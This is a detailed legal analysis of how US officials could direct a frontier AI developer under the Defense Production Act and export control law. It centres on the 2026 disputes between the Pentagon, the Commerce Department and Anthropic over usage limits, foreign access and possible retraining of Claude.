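# Can the US government direct a private AI company through export control law and the Defense Production Act? The legal routes and their limits

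## What would it mean for the government to direct a private AI company, and which laws could do it?

A private company in the United States decides what it makes, whom it serves and whom it hires, within the limits of the law. This includes frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Federal officials buy from these companies and also worry about what hostile states might do with their products. Twice in 2026, they turned to statutes that Congress had written with other industries in mind. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by the end of the week, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*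 (2026). On 12 June, according to his later article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, by the company's account, ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Neither act ended Anthropic's private ownership, but a privately owned company can still be a government-directed entity. This means that officials decide important matters such as what it builds, whom it serves or who may work on it. How close an order comes to making a company government-directed depends on which decisions it takes away from the company's managers.

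### Seven steps of control

The things officials might do to a company form a rough scale, from those that leave its judgement alone to those that replace it.

1. Demanding information. The company must report what it is doing and may go on doing it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report on their training activities, their safety tests and their model weights.
2. Forbidding transactions. Officials bar a sale, a transfer or a disclosure, or allow it only under a licence. The Commerce Department has done this for years to companies that sell advanced chips to China.
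3. Taking priority as a customer. The company sells what it already sells but must fill the government's order first. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, as Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, recalls, the government put its contracts for food, bottled water and manufactured housing at the head of the queue.
4. Dictating terms of supply. Officials decide how much the company supplies, to whom and on what conditions. For an AI developer this could mean handing over an existing model without the limits that its contracts normally place on use.
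5. Dictating what is built. The company must make something it does not make now, such as a version of its model retrained to do what the present one refuses.
6. Choosing managers or staff. Officials appoint or remove the people who run the company, or decide who may work on a project.
7. Owning the company. The government buys the business or takes it by compulsion.

The scale ranks orders by how much of the company's judgement they replace, not by how much they harm the company. A ban on serving anyone abroad could cost a developer far more than an order to serve the military first. The steps also overlap. For example, a rule that keeps foreign citizens away from a model determines who may work on it, even though no official has chosen individual employees.

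Reporting duties and priority orders leave a company largely in charge of itself. It begins to be government-directed when officials dictate its terms, products or personnel. A broad enough ban can have the same effect, because the government then decides whom the company serves. Outright government ownership doesn't count as directing a private company, because the company is no longer private.

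### What a frontier developer has that officials might want

A frontier developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, files containing the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or consent, and nobody can recall a copy once it has left. This makes the weights an obvious object for export control law, and Rozenshtein considers them its cleanest fit.

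Training and running a model also takes data centres full of specialised chips, which developers often rent from cloud companies. Amazon, for instance, supplies computing power to Anthropic and is also a major investor in it. Officials can therefore put pressure on a developer through its suppliers, or through chip rules that don't mention models.

Most customers have only remote access to a model, meaning that they use it over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. A developer can switch this access off quickly, and Anthropic did so within hours of receiving the June letter. An order to cut off access has a less secure legal basis than its practical effect might suggest, because export controls have traditionally not restricted foreign use of American online software. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 uses "remote access" in a different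 sense from using somebody else's finished model. It deals with remote access to chips, which generally means renting computing power in another company's data centre, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

Frontier developers recruit researchers from all over the world, so a control on weights would also affect employees who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that the control might shut out some of the people who could fix the fault that alarmed the government.

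What a customer can get from a model also depends on the developer's training choices and usage policy, and the difference between the two was central to the February dispute. Training choices determine what the model learns, including which requests it learns to refuse, and their results are stored in the weights. A usage policy is a set of contract terms restricting what the model may be used for. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Both may look like the same refusal to a customer, but lawyers can remove a contract term in an afternoon, while changing what a model has learned takes engineers, data and computing time.

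### The three bodies of law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Items they cover are "subject to the EAR", but whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The regulations mainly forbid companies from sending or revealing certain things without permission.

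The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) place similar controls on weapons. The State Department administers them under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. They cover defense articles (items on an official list of military goods), technical data (the information needed to make or use those items), and defense services (help given to foreign persons with those items). Companies that make or export defense articles must register with the department, and they generally need its approval before any of the three reaches a foreign person. These rules, too, mainly prohibit actions rather than require them. They would matter to an AI developer if officials classed a model, or work on a model, as a defense article, technical data, or a defense service, since the State Department's rules are stricter for exporters than Commerce's.

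The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the law that can compel a company to act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III offers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, including one to set up voluntary agreements with industry. The Biden administration based its AI reporting requirements on Title VII. Title I matters most for control because it also contains the allocation power, which lets the President decide how materials, services and facilities are distributed, and on what conditions.

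The DPA gives most of these powers to the President, who has delegated them to federal departments. Under Title I, the Commerce Department writes the main regulations for industry, called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). A contract or order that officials mark under those rules is a rated order, which the supplier must generally accept and perform ahead of unrated work. The Pentagon routinely uses rated orders to buy software and IT services as well as hardware.

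The DPA is also the least permanent of the three statutes. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress passed it with seven titles and let four lapse in 1953, ending the powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and real estate loans. Most of the remaining provisions have an expiry date. The latest extension (Congressional Record, 2026) moved that date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the act containing it became law in early September. If Congress does not act again, the powers could lapse, as they did in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions that never expire, including the sections on voluntary agreements and on the Committee on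 Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment in American companies.

Congress may also narrow the Act. In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 but let the President use the priorities power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Current law requires no such declaration, but the President must deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". According to the Congressional Research Service, he must also find both that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The bill would add the emergency condition to these requirements.

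Officials can use the export control rules in the EAR and ITAR to stop a developer from releasing its model to someone, but not to make it build a model, supply one to the military or keep an unprofitable service running. Under the DPA, they can require a company to accept a contract it would rather refuse. The difference also matters in practice, because a company can obey a ban by doing nothing, but to obey an order to produce, it has to put its own employees to work. Officials then depend on engineers who may think the order is wrong.

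The contrast is not absolute. The government can use the DPA's allocation power to keep goods from civilian buyers, as it did when it rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War. An official who can refuse permission can also set conditions for granting it. Commerce lifted the June order on June 30, after Anthropic had put new safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

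### Where an order gets its force

The executive branch can direct a private company only if an act of Congress or the Constitution authorizes it to. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) when it rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief but gives him no general power over industry, so a dispute with an AI developer will usually depend on the wording of a statute.

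Officials may act on those words through several kinds of document, of which a statute ranks highest. Both houses of Congress pass it, it binds the President as well as companies, and only Congress can amend or repeal it.

A department issues a regulation using power that a statute has delegated to it. The regulation binds everyone within its terms, and it also binds the department until the department changes the text. Departments must usually publish a draft and invite comments first, but export rules often skip that stage. The November 2026 chip rule, for example, took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Undoing a regulation also takes formal steps. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of certain advanced models on the export control list. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and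 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the formal rescission, including the removal of the entry for model weights, to 19 November 2026. In the year and a half between, the rule remained in the regulations but the department declined to enforce it. The rescission was therefore slower than Rozenshtein suggests in writing that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

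An executive order is the President's instruction to his own officials. It can impose duties on a company only where a statute or the Constitution gives him the power to do so, and a successor can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's AI order at the start of his second term. Many executive orders only assign existing powers to departments and create no new ones. For example, a 2012 order divides the DPA's powers among the departments. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that the President amended that order in September 2026 so that the two departments could each use certain energy powers independently.

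A letter to a single company has legal force only through the regulation and statute behind it. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for named transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. New rules continue to include this power; the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November rule lets BIS use it for chips at risk of ending up in a restricted data centre. The government does not publish these letters. In June it disclosed neither the order to Anthropic nor its legal basis, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) inferred from press reports that the Export Control Reform Act was the likely source. When a letter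 is unpublished, outsiders may not know which statute it relies on, which makes it harder to check than a published regulation.

A threat to use a power is not legally binding, but it may still work. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who observes that a power officials might have can give them enough leverage to get a result through consultation, without invoking the law.

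## What can the government order an AI company to supply under the Defense Production Act?

The leverage officials gain by threatening to use the DPA depends partly on what they could lawfully order. Title I of the Act is strongest when a company already sells what the government wants. A frontier developer sells remote access to its models, so requiring it to fill a federal order for that access before other customers' orders would be an ordinary use of the Act. Orders to change a model's usage terms or to retrain it raise harder questions, because the company can argue that it doesn't sell either service.

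### The powers and their limits

Section 101 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) first lets the President set priorities by requiring companies to perform contracts he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any other contract or order. To secure that priority, he may also require any person he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. The same subsection gives him an allocation power, which he may use in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense.

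Lawyers can disagree about how far compelled acceptance goes. Rozenshtein groups it with allocation because both go well beyond moving the government's order ahead of others. But Congress put it in the clause on priorities, for the purpose of assuring them, so a company could argue that it only stops suppliers from avoiding a priority order by refusing the contract, and doesn't let officials assign work at will. The government could reply that a power over "any person he finds to be capable" must cover some who don't want the work. On either reading, officials can compel a company to accept an order for something it already sells. Section 4511 excludes employment contracts from the priorities power, so officials can't use it to make an engineer take or keep a job.

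The findings the President must make depend on what he is doing. For a priority order, he must deem the contract necessary or appropriate and find the supplier capable of performing it. Subsection (b) also requires him to find scarcity and a risk of appreciable hardship, but only when he controls "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The Congressional Research Service says every use of Title I requires those two findings, which is broader than the subsection's wording. An order that puts the Pentagon first in one developer's queue doesn't control a market. A rule setting how many advanced chips each data centre may buy probably would, and the President would have to approve the findings for it under the 2012 executive order on DPA powers.

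It is less clear whether subsection (b) protects customers of an online service. The subsection refers to "material", which the Act defines to include products and the services ancillary to using them. A developer could argue that access to its model is ancillary to the chips or software behind it. If that argument failed, the government could control the general supply of model access without making the extra findings that subsection (b) requires.

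The Act also defines "national defense" broadly, which favours the government. The term includes military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a think tank, notes that officials can use the Act in peacetime and for non-military purposes. An order for a model to look for flaws in power companies' software could therefore qualify, as could an order from an army command.

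"Services" include any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item. A "critical technology" is any technology the President designates as essential to the national defense, and a critical technology item is a material that employs or derives from one. These definitions are so broad that a developer would have trouble arguing that running a model falls entirely outside the Act.

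Under Section 4514, officials may not use the Act to impose wage or price controls unless Congress first authorizes them by joint resolution. Officials can make a developer serve the government first, but without that authorization they can't set the price of its service across the market. Under the same section, they need authorization from the President or a cabinet-level designee to use Title I to make a private person help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities.

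Anyone who wilfully disobeys Title I, or an order under it, commits a crime under section 4513 and faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but individuals, including executives, can go to prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that disobeyed the injunction would be in contempt.

### How a rated order works

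Under the DPAS regulations, a Pentagon contracting officer can place a rated order with an AI developer for an approved programme without a new decision by the President. The 2012 executive order gives the Commerce Department authority over most industrial goods and services, including computing, while other departments handle food, energy, health and other resources. Within Commerce, BIS runs both DPAS and the export controls. Commerce allows several agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, to place rated orders for approved programmes. The head of the responsible department must already have determined in writing that the programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

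The order must carry a priority rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" is not acceptable), a signature and a statement that it is a rated order certified for national defense use. The rating starts with DO or DX, followed by a symbol for the programme, such as A7 for electronic and communications equipment. DO orders take precedence over unrated work and rank equally with one another. DX orders take precedence over both, and the Pentagon reserves them for the most urgent programmes. Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave a DX rating to mine-resistant vehicles in 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq.

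The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give reasons for a rejection in writing. Emergency preparedness orders can shorten the limit to as little as six hours after a disaster or twelve hours before an imminent one. An AI company without a contracts team experienced in federal work could easily miss such a deadline.

Acceptance is the rule, and section 700.13 of the regulations lists the exceptions. In some cases the supplier must reject the order as written:

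- It can't deliver by the requested date. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet, and it can't use a conflict with unrated or lower-rated work as an excuse.
- A DO order would interfere with a DO or DX order that it has already accepted, or a DX order would interfere with an earlier DX order. Here too it must offer the earliest possible date.

In other cases the supplier may choose to reject, as long as it doesn't discriminate among customers:

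- The buyer won't or can't meet its regular terms of sale or payment.
- It doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
- It makes the item or provides the service only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it sold.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
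- Accepting would break another rule or order that Commerce has issued under the DPA or a related statute.

Commerce can direct a supplier to accept an order despite these optional grounds for rejection. The Pentagon can't do so alone, so it would need Commerce to step in if a developer used one of them to reject its order.

The regulations also bar a supplier from charging more for a rated order, or imposing different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. They do not entitle the government to a discount. If a developer publishes its prices and standard terms, these provide a benchmark, but many large AI contracts are individually negotiated, so the parties may disagree about what is comparable.

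Once the supplier accepts the order, it must schedule its work to meet the delivery date. It needs to change its existing schedule only if it can't otherwise deliver on time, but it may then have to divert a service it is already performing for somebody else. It must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the contract, and they must do the same with theirs. An order to an AI developer can therefore give the same priority to work at a cloud company, a network operator and a repair contractor.

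A company can't use a rating to buy more supplies than it needs or to get them sooner than it needs them. It also needs specific authority to use a rating to expand its plant or buy production equipment. A developer with a rated order for model access therefore couldn't rely on the rating alone to get chips for a new data centre ahead of other customers.

If the order causes exceptional hardship, the supplier can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. It generally has to keep complying while Commerce considers the request.

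### How an allocation order differs

With a rated order the government buys something. With an allocation order it decides how a supply is shared out, and it need not be the customer at all. For computing, these orders come from Commerce, in three forms:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A cloud provider might have to hold back a tenth of its chips.
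- A directive tells a company to take or stop taking certain actions. It can require the company to reduce one kind of output, divert supply to another, or deliver a set quantity by a set date.
- An allotment caps the amount of a material, service or facility that may go to a particular use. Commerce might limit the computing power available for training new commercial models.

A company has fewer grounds for refusing an allocation order than a rated order, because the optional grounds for rejecting a rated order don't apply. A company that can't comply fully must immediately tell Commerce how far it can comply and why it can't do more.

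Commerce's regulations limit when and how it can allocate. As a matter of policy, it may do so only when rated orders can't secure enough supply for national defense, or when using them would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. It should also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. A developer singled out for an allocation order would have a good argument under these rules, but Commerce could amend them. The statute's own language on conditions is very broad. It entitles small businesses to a fair share of any allocated material, as far as practicable, but that would not help a large developer.

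### What presidents have done with these powers

The government ran its fullest allocation system during the Korean War. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951, federal agencies estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes would need each quarter. The National Production Authority, then part of the Commerce Department, compared those estimates with the expected supply and issued allotments, which manufacturers passed down to their subcontractors. A civilian manufacturer with the money, workers and customers to make more goods could still lack permission to buy the metal. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since then, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge cited by Rozenshtein.

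Rated orders, by contrast, are routine. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year. Most make no noticeable difference to the supplier, because it wanted the business and had the capacity. The rating matters when two customers need the same part or production line at the same time.

Officials used both powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services placed a rated order worth $489.4 million with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. The company didn't normally make ventilators, but it was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm, so the order is weak evidence that officials could force an unwilling company to make a new kind of product. The same month, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep masks and medical gloves in the country. Customs officers held export shipments while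 the agency decided whether to release them, return them to the domestic market or buy them under a rated order.

A priority order can hurt a company that never receives it, as happened during the vaccine programme. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had to give Horizon's production slots to priority-rated vaccine orders. Horizon depended on Catalent's production line, much as an AI developer may depend on rented chips to run its model.

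In 2026 the administration used Title I in a dispute with a state. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) announced an order of 13 March telling an oil company, Sable Offshore, to restart oil production and a pipeline in California, where state regulators were blocking the restart. In the order, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) relied on the general powers in section 101(a) and a separate power in section 101(c) to maximize domestic energy supplies. California sued. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* that Judge Stephen Wilson refused on 19 August to block the restart. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*, he held that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability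 to run the onshore pipeline.

The ruling helps the government in two ways that could matter to AI companies. Wilson read the Act broadly, saying it gives the President "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry", in a passage quoted on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. His reasoning also suggests that a developer under a DPA order could not refuse by citing a conflicting state AI law. But Sable wanted the order, and the Roosevelt Institute notes that the company itself went to court for a declaration that the order freed it from state law. The judge therefore did not have to decide what officials can make a reluctant company do. An order for AI services would also ordinarily lack the support of the energy provision. Goldberg expects more litigation over whether such orders are legal.

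### An order for 15,000 accelerators

Suppose a frontier developer controls 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It uses 45,000 to serve commercial customers, 40,000 to train its next model and 10,000 for research and safety testing, and leaves 5,000 idle. The Pentagon sends it a DO-rated order for a year of inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The developer already sells the model, the Pentagon accepts the developer's usual terms, and the work needs 15,000 accelerators.

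The developer has 15 working days to answer. It has no good ground for refusing, because it already provides this service and being fully booked with commercial orders is not an excuse. Its idle chips cover a third of the order, so it must take the other 10,000 from existing work. Its managers can choose which unrated work to cut first, because the regulations don't specify this.

| Use of accelerators | Before the order | If the developer protects customers | If it protects training |
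|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rated order | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Commercial customers | 45,000 | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| Training the next model | 40,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Research and safety testing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Idle | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer maintains full capacity for its customers, a training run that would have taken 90 days takes about 120, assuming speed is proportional to the number of chips. If it keeps the training run on schedule instead, commercial customers lose 22 per cent of their capacity and may see slower answers, lower usage limits or a waiting list. Some customers will have contracts that promise a level of service, but a separate provision of the DPA gives the developer some protection from their claims.

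The developer couldn't avoid this order by arguing that its training cluster is for its own use. The own-use exception concerns what the government is buying, which here is inference, and the developer sells that every day. The exception would help if the Pentagon asked for a more capable model that the developer had kept for its own researchers and never offered to a customer. The developer could also object to an order for 15,000 accelerators without a model if it had never rented out hardware.

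An earlier rated order matters only if the developer lacks the capacity to fill both orders. Suppose 8,000 of the 45,000 chips serving customers are already working on another agency's DO order. The developer can still find 15,000 chips elsewhere for a new DO order. But if the new order needed 95,000, only 92,000 would be available without disturbing the earlier one, and the developer would have to reject the requested date and offer the earliest date it could meet. A DX order would take precedence over both the earlier DO order and the commercial work.

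The Pentagon also has to pay the developer. If the developer's regular price works out to $3 per accelerator-hour, using 15,000 chips for a year costs about $394 million. The developer may still lose customers or time that it values more than the payment.

The effect is different if the developer rents some of its chips. Suppose it uses 100,000 chips, and 60,000 of them belong to a cloud provider that has 500,000 in all. If the developer receives the order and needs some of the rented chips to fill it, it must pass the rating on to the provider. The provider then has to put that work ahead of work for its unrated customers, including the developer's rivals, so the rating protects part of the developer's supply.

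If the cloud provider instead receives an order for 15,000 accelerators to run the Pentagon's own software, the developer is one of the customers that could lose chips. A cut shared evenly across all 500,000 chips would take 3 per cent of each customer's supply, including 1,800 of the developer's chips, but the regulations don't require the provider to share it evenly. If the Pentagon needed a particular type of chip at one site, all 15,000 could come from the developer. The developer couldn't reject the order, because it was addressed to the provider. It could only complain to the provider or ask Commerce for help.

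The Pentagon might also order the developer's model from a cloud provider that resells access to it. The provider couldn't easily claim that it doesn't perform that service. It is less clear whether the provider could lawfully offer access on terms that the developer had forbidden, and the developer might have to contest that point even though the order was addressed to the provider.

### How long Title I will last

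Title I is in force at the start of December 2026. The Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (H.R. 6500), which President Trump signed on 2 September, extended it to 11 December, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Congress has not yet agreed on what will replace that extension. Government funding runs out on the same day, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that the White House has suggested another short-term funding bill, which could run through 31 March. Congress could include a further DPA extension in that bill or in the annual defense authorization act, which it used in December 2025 to extend the powers from January to September 2026.

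If Congress missed the deadline, officials would lose the power to issue new orders under section 4511. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that would survive: the bar on wage and price controls (4514), the protection from liability for companies that obey DPA orders (4557), and the sections on voluntary agreements (4558) and CFIUS (4565). Contracts made under the Act before it expired would remain valid, but it is less certain that they would keep priority over other work. The Pentagon would also retain a narrower power to prioritize orders for the armed forces under the Selective Service Act, which has no expiry date and provides part of the legal basis for the DPAS.

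The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the House Committee on Financial Services approved in April, would extend Title I and rewrite parts of it. It would remove the words "or appropriate", so the President would have to deem an order necessary. He would still make that judgement, so the change might not stop many orders. The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000.

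The bill's best-known change is to require a declared emergency, but this requirement may not apply to every use of Title I. The drafters put it in subsection (b), alongside the findings required to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. On a literal reading, the President would need a declared emergency to ration chips across the economy but not to place an ordinary rated order with one developer. The Congressional Research Service instead reads the requirement as a condition of using Title I at all. The bill would also limit control of the civilian market to a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

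Another clause would let the head of any agency with delegated Title I powers, in consultation with an interagency committee, waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. Officials could argue that those regulations include the rules on when a supplier may reject a rated order. The clause uses the CFIUS section's definition of critical technologies, which draws heavily on export control lists. Advanced AI chips are on those lists, but Commerce removed the entry for model weights in November, so the waiver would apply more clearly to hardware than to models.

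The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

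## Could the DPA force a company to drop its usage limits or retrain its model?

A rated order for model access is easiest to defend when the Pentagon accepts the developer's usual terms. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about those terms. The Pentagon already had Anthropic's model and wanted to use it without two restrictions in the contract.

### The dispute over two limits

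American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

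In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon platform that gives its staff access to AI models. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth then made the demand general policy. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

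Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law did not address. Grantham-Philips reports that the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Copp and Duncan report in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that Amodei argued neither limit would interfere with the department's work. By both sides' accounts, the limits made little difference to current operations, and the dispute was about whether a supplier could set them at all.

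Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. A senior defense official told Copp and Duncan that the Pentagon would use Anthropic under the Act "regardless of if they want to or not".

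Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk. By that evening, the administration had "apparently dropped the DPA threat", according to Lawfare. The district court in California held the designation unlawful in August, but Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a split appeals panel in Washington has let the Pentagon exclude Claude.

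There has been no public report of a DPA order against Anthropic since then. The court's account of the next two months describes more bargaining over contract language in March and discussions about a new model in April, but no such order. Agencies don't normally announce rated orders, so the lack of reports doesn't prove there wasn't one. Still, Anthropic was suing the government for most of this time and would have had good reason to tell the judge about an order.

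Trump did leave a vaguer threat in place. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. He also warned, without naming a statute, that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company didn't help, with civil and criminal consequences.

In a national security memorandum of 5 June, the president used the government's power as a customer, directing agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. This matters to suppliers because an "any lawful use" clause bars only unlawful uses,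 and a Secretary can rewrite a department directive without asking Congress.

### The same model on different terms

Rozenshtein distinguishes between two demands the Pentagon could have made under the DPA. It could have demanded the same model without the contractual limits, or a model that Anthropic has retrained to remove its learned safeguards. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contractual limits, and the government has a serious argument for that demand.

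The government would argue that it was ordering an existing product, because striking two clauses from a contract doesn't change the model's weights or abilities. The facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California support this argument. The limits on Pentagon work existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used the model. The company also set different terms for different customers and gave up most of its remaining restrictions during the talks, so it would have trouble arguing that its terms of use are a fixed part of the product.

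Title I offers the government two routes. It could place a rated order for Claude on "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic could reject the order because the buyer wouldn't meet its regular terms of sale, but Commerce could then direct it to accept. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate. Read literally, this could include a condition that the supplier not restrict lawful military uses.

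Anthropic would answer that it has never sold Claude to anyone without these two limits, so the Pentagon was asking for a service that doesn't exist. Its usage policy describes the forbidden uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". On this view the limits tell the buyer what the product is fit to do, like the maximum load marked on a crane. The company could also say that it met the DPAS rule on equal terms, since it was already offering the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers.

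On allocation, the company could argue that "conditions" means conditions on how a supply is shared out. In the Korean War, such conditions bound the manufacturers who received the metal. The Pentagon would instead be using the word to free itself, the recipient, from the seller's conditions. Commerce's policy of allocating only when rated orders can't secure enough supply would also help the company, since nobody claimed that Claude was scarce.

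In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), published five years before the dispute, James Baker called the allocation clause's language "broad, if not breathtaking". He wrote that officials and companies had had no occasion since the Korean War to test what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean. He advised the executive branch to get an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and urged Congress to give more guidance. He also suspected that presidents might hesitate to use the clause because it was so broad.

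Other specialists disagree about who would win. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government, but he also quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, who considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk". Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told Grantham-Philips that he would expect the government to lose and that officials had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. The Act's text supports the government more than Dodge allows, but he is right about the history, and a court would have almost no earlier cases to guide it.

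A DPA order might have helped the Pentagon less than it seems. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the military's systems, so only the contract prevented the two forbidden uses. For those copies, an order would mainly have removed the risk of a claim for breach of contract. It would have mattered more for future models, which Anthropic could otherwise decline to supply.

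### A model with different training

Removing the contractual limits doesn't change what a model has been trained to refuse. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov had weaker safeguards. They recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see, and they couldn't block anything. If the Pentagon struck out the contract terms and the model still refused a task, only retraining would remove the refusal.

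Nothing in the court's account suggests that Hegseth asked for this in February. But in his January memorandum he also addressed training, barring the department from using models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and ordering benchmarks for "model objectivity". A later demand to change how a model behaves would therefore be consistent with existing policy.

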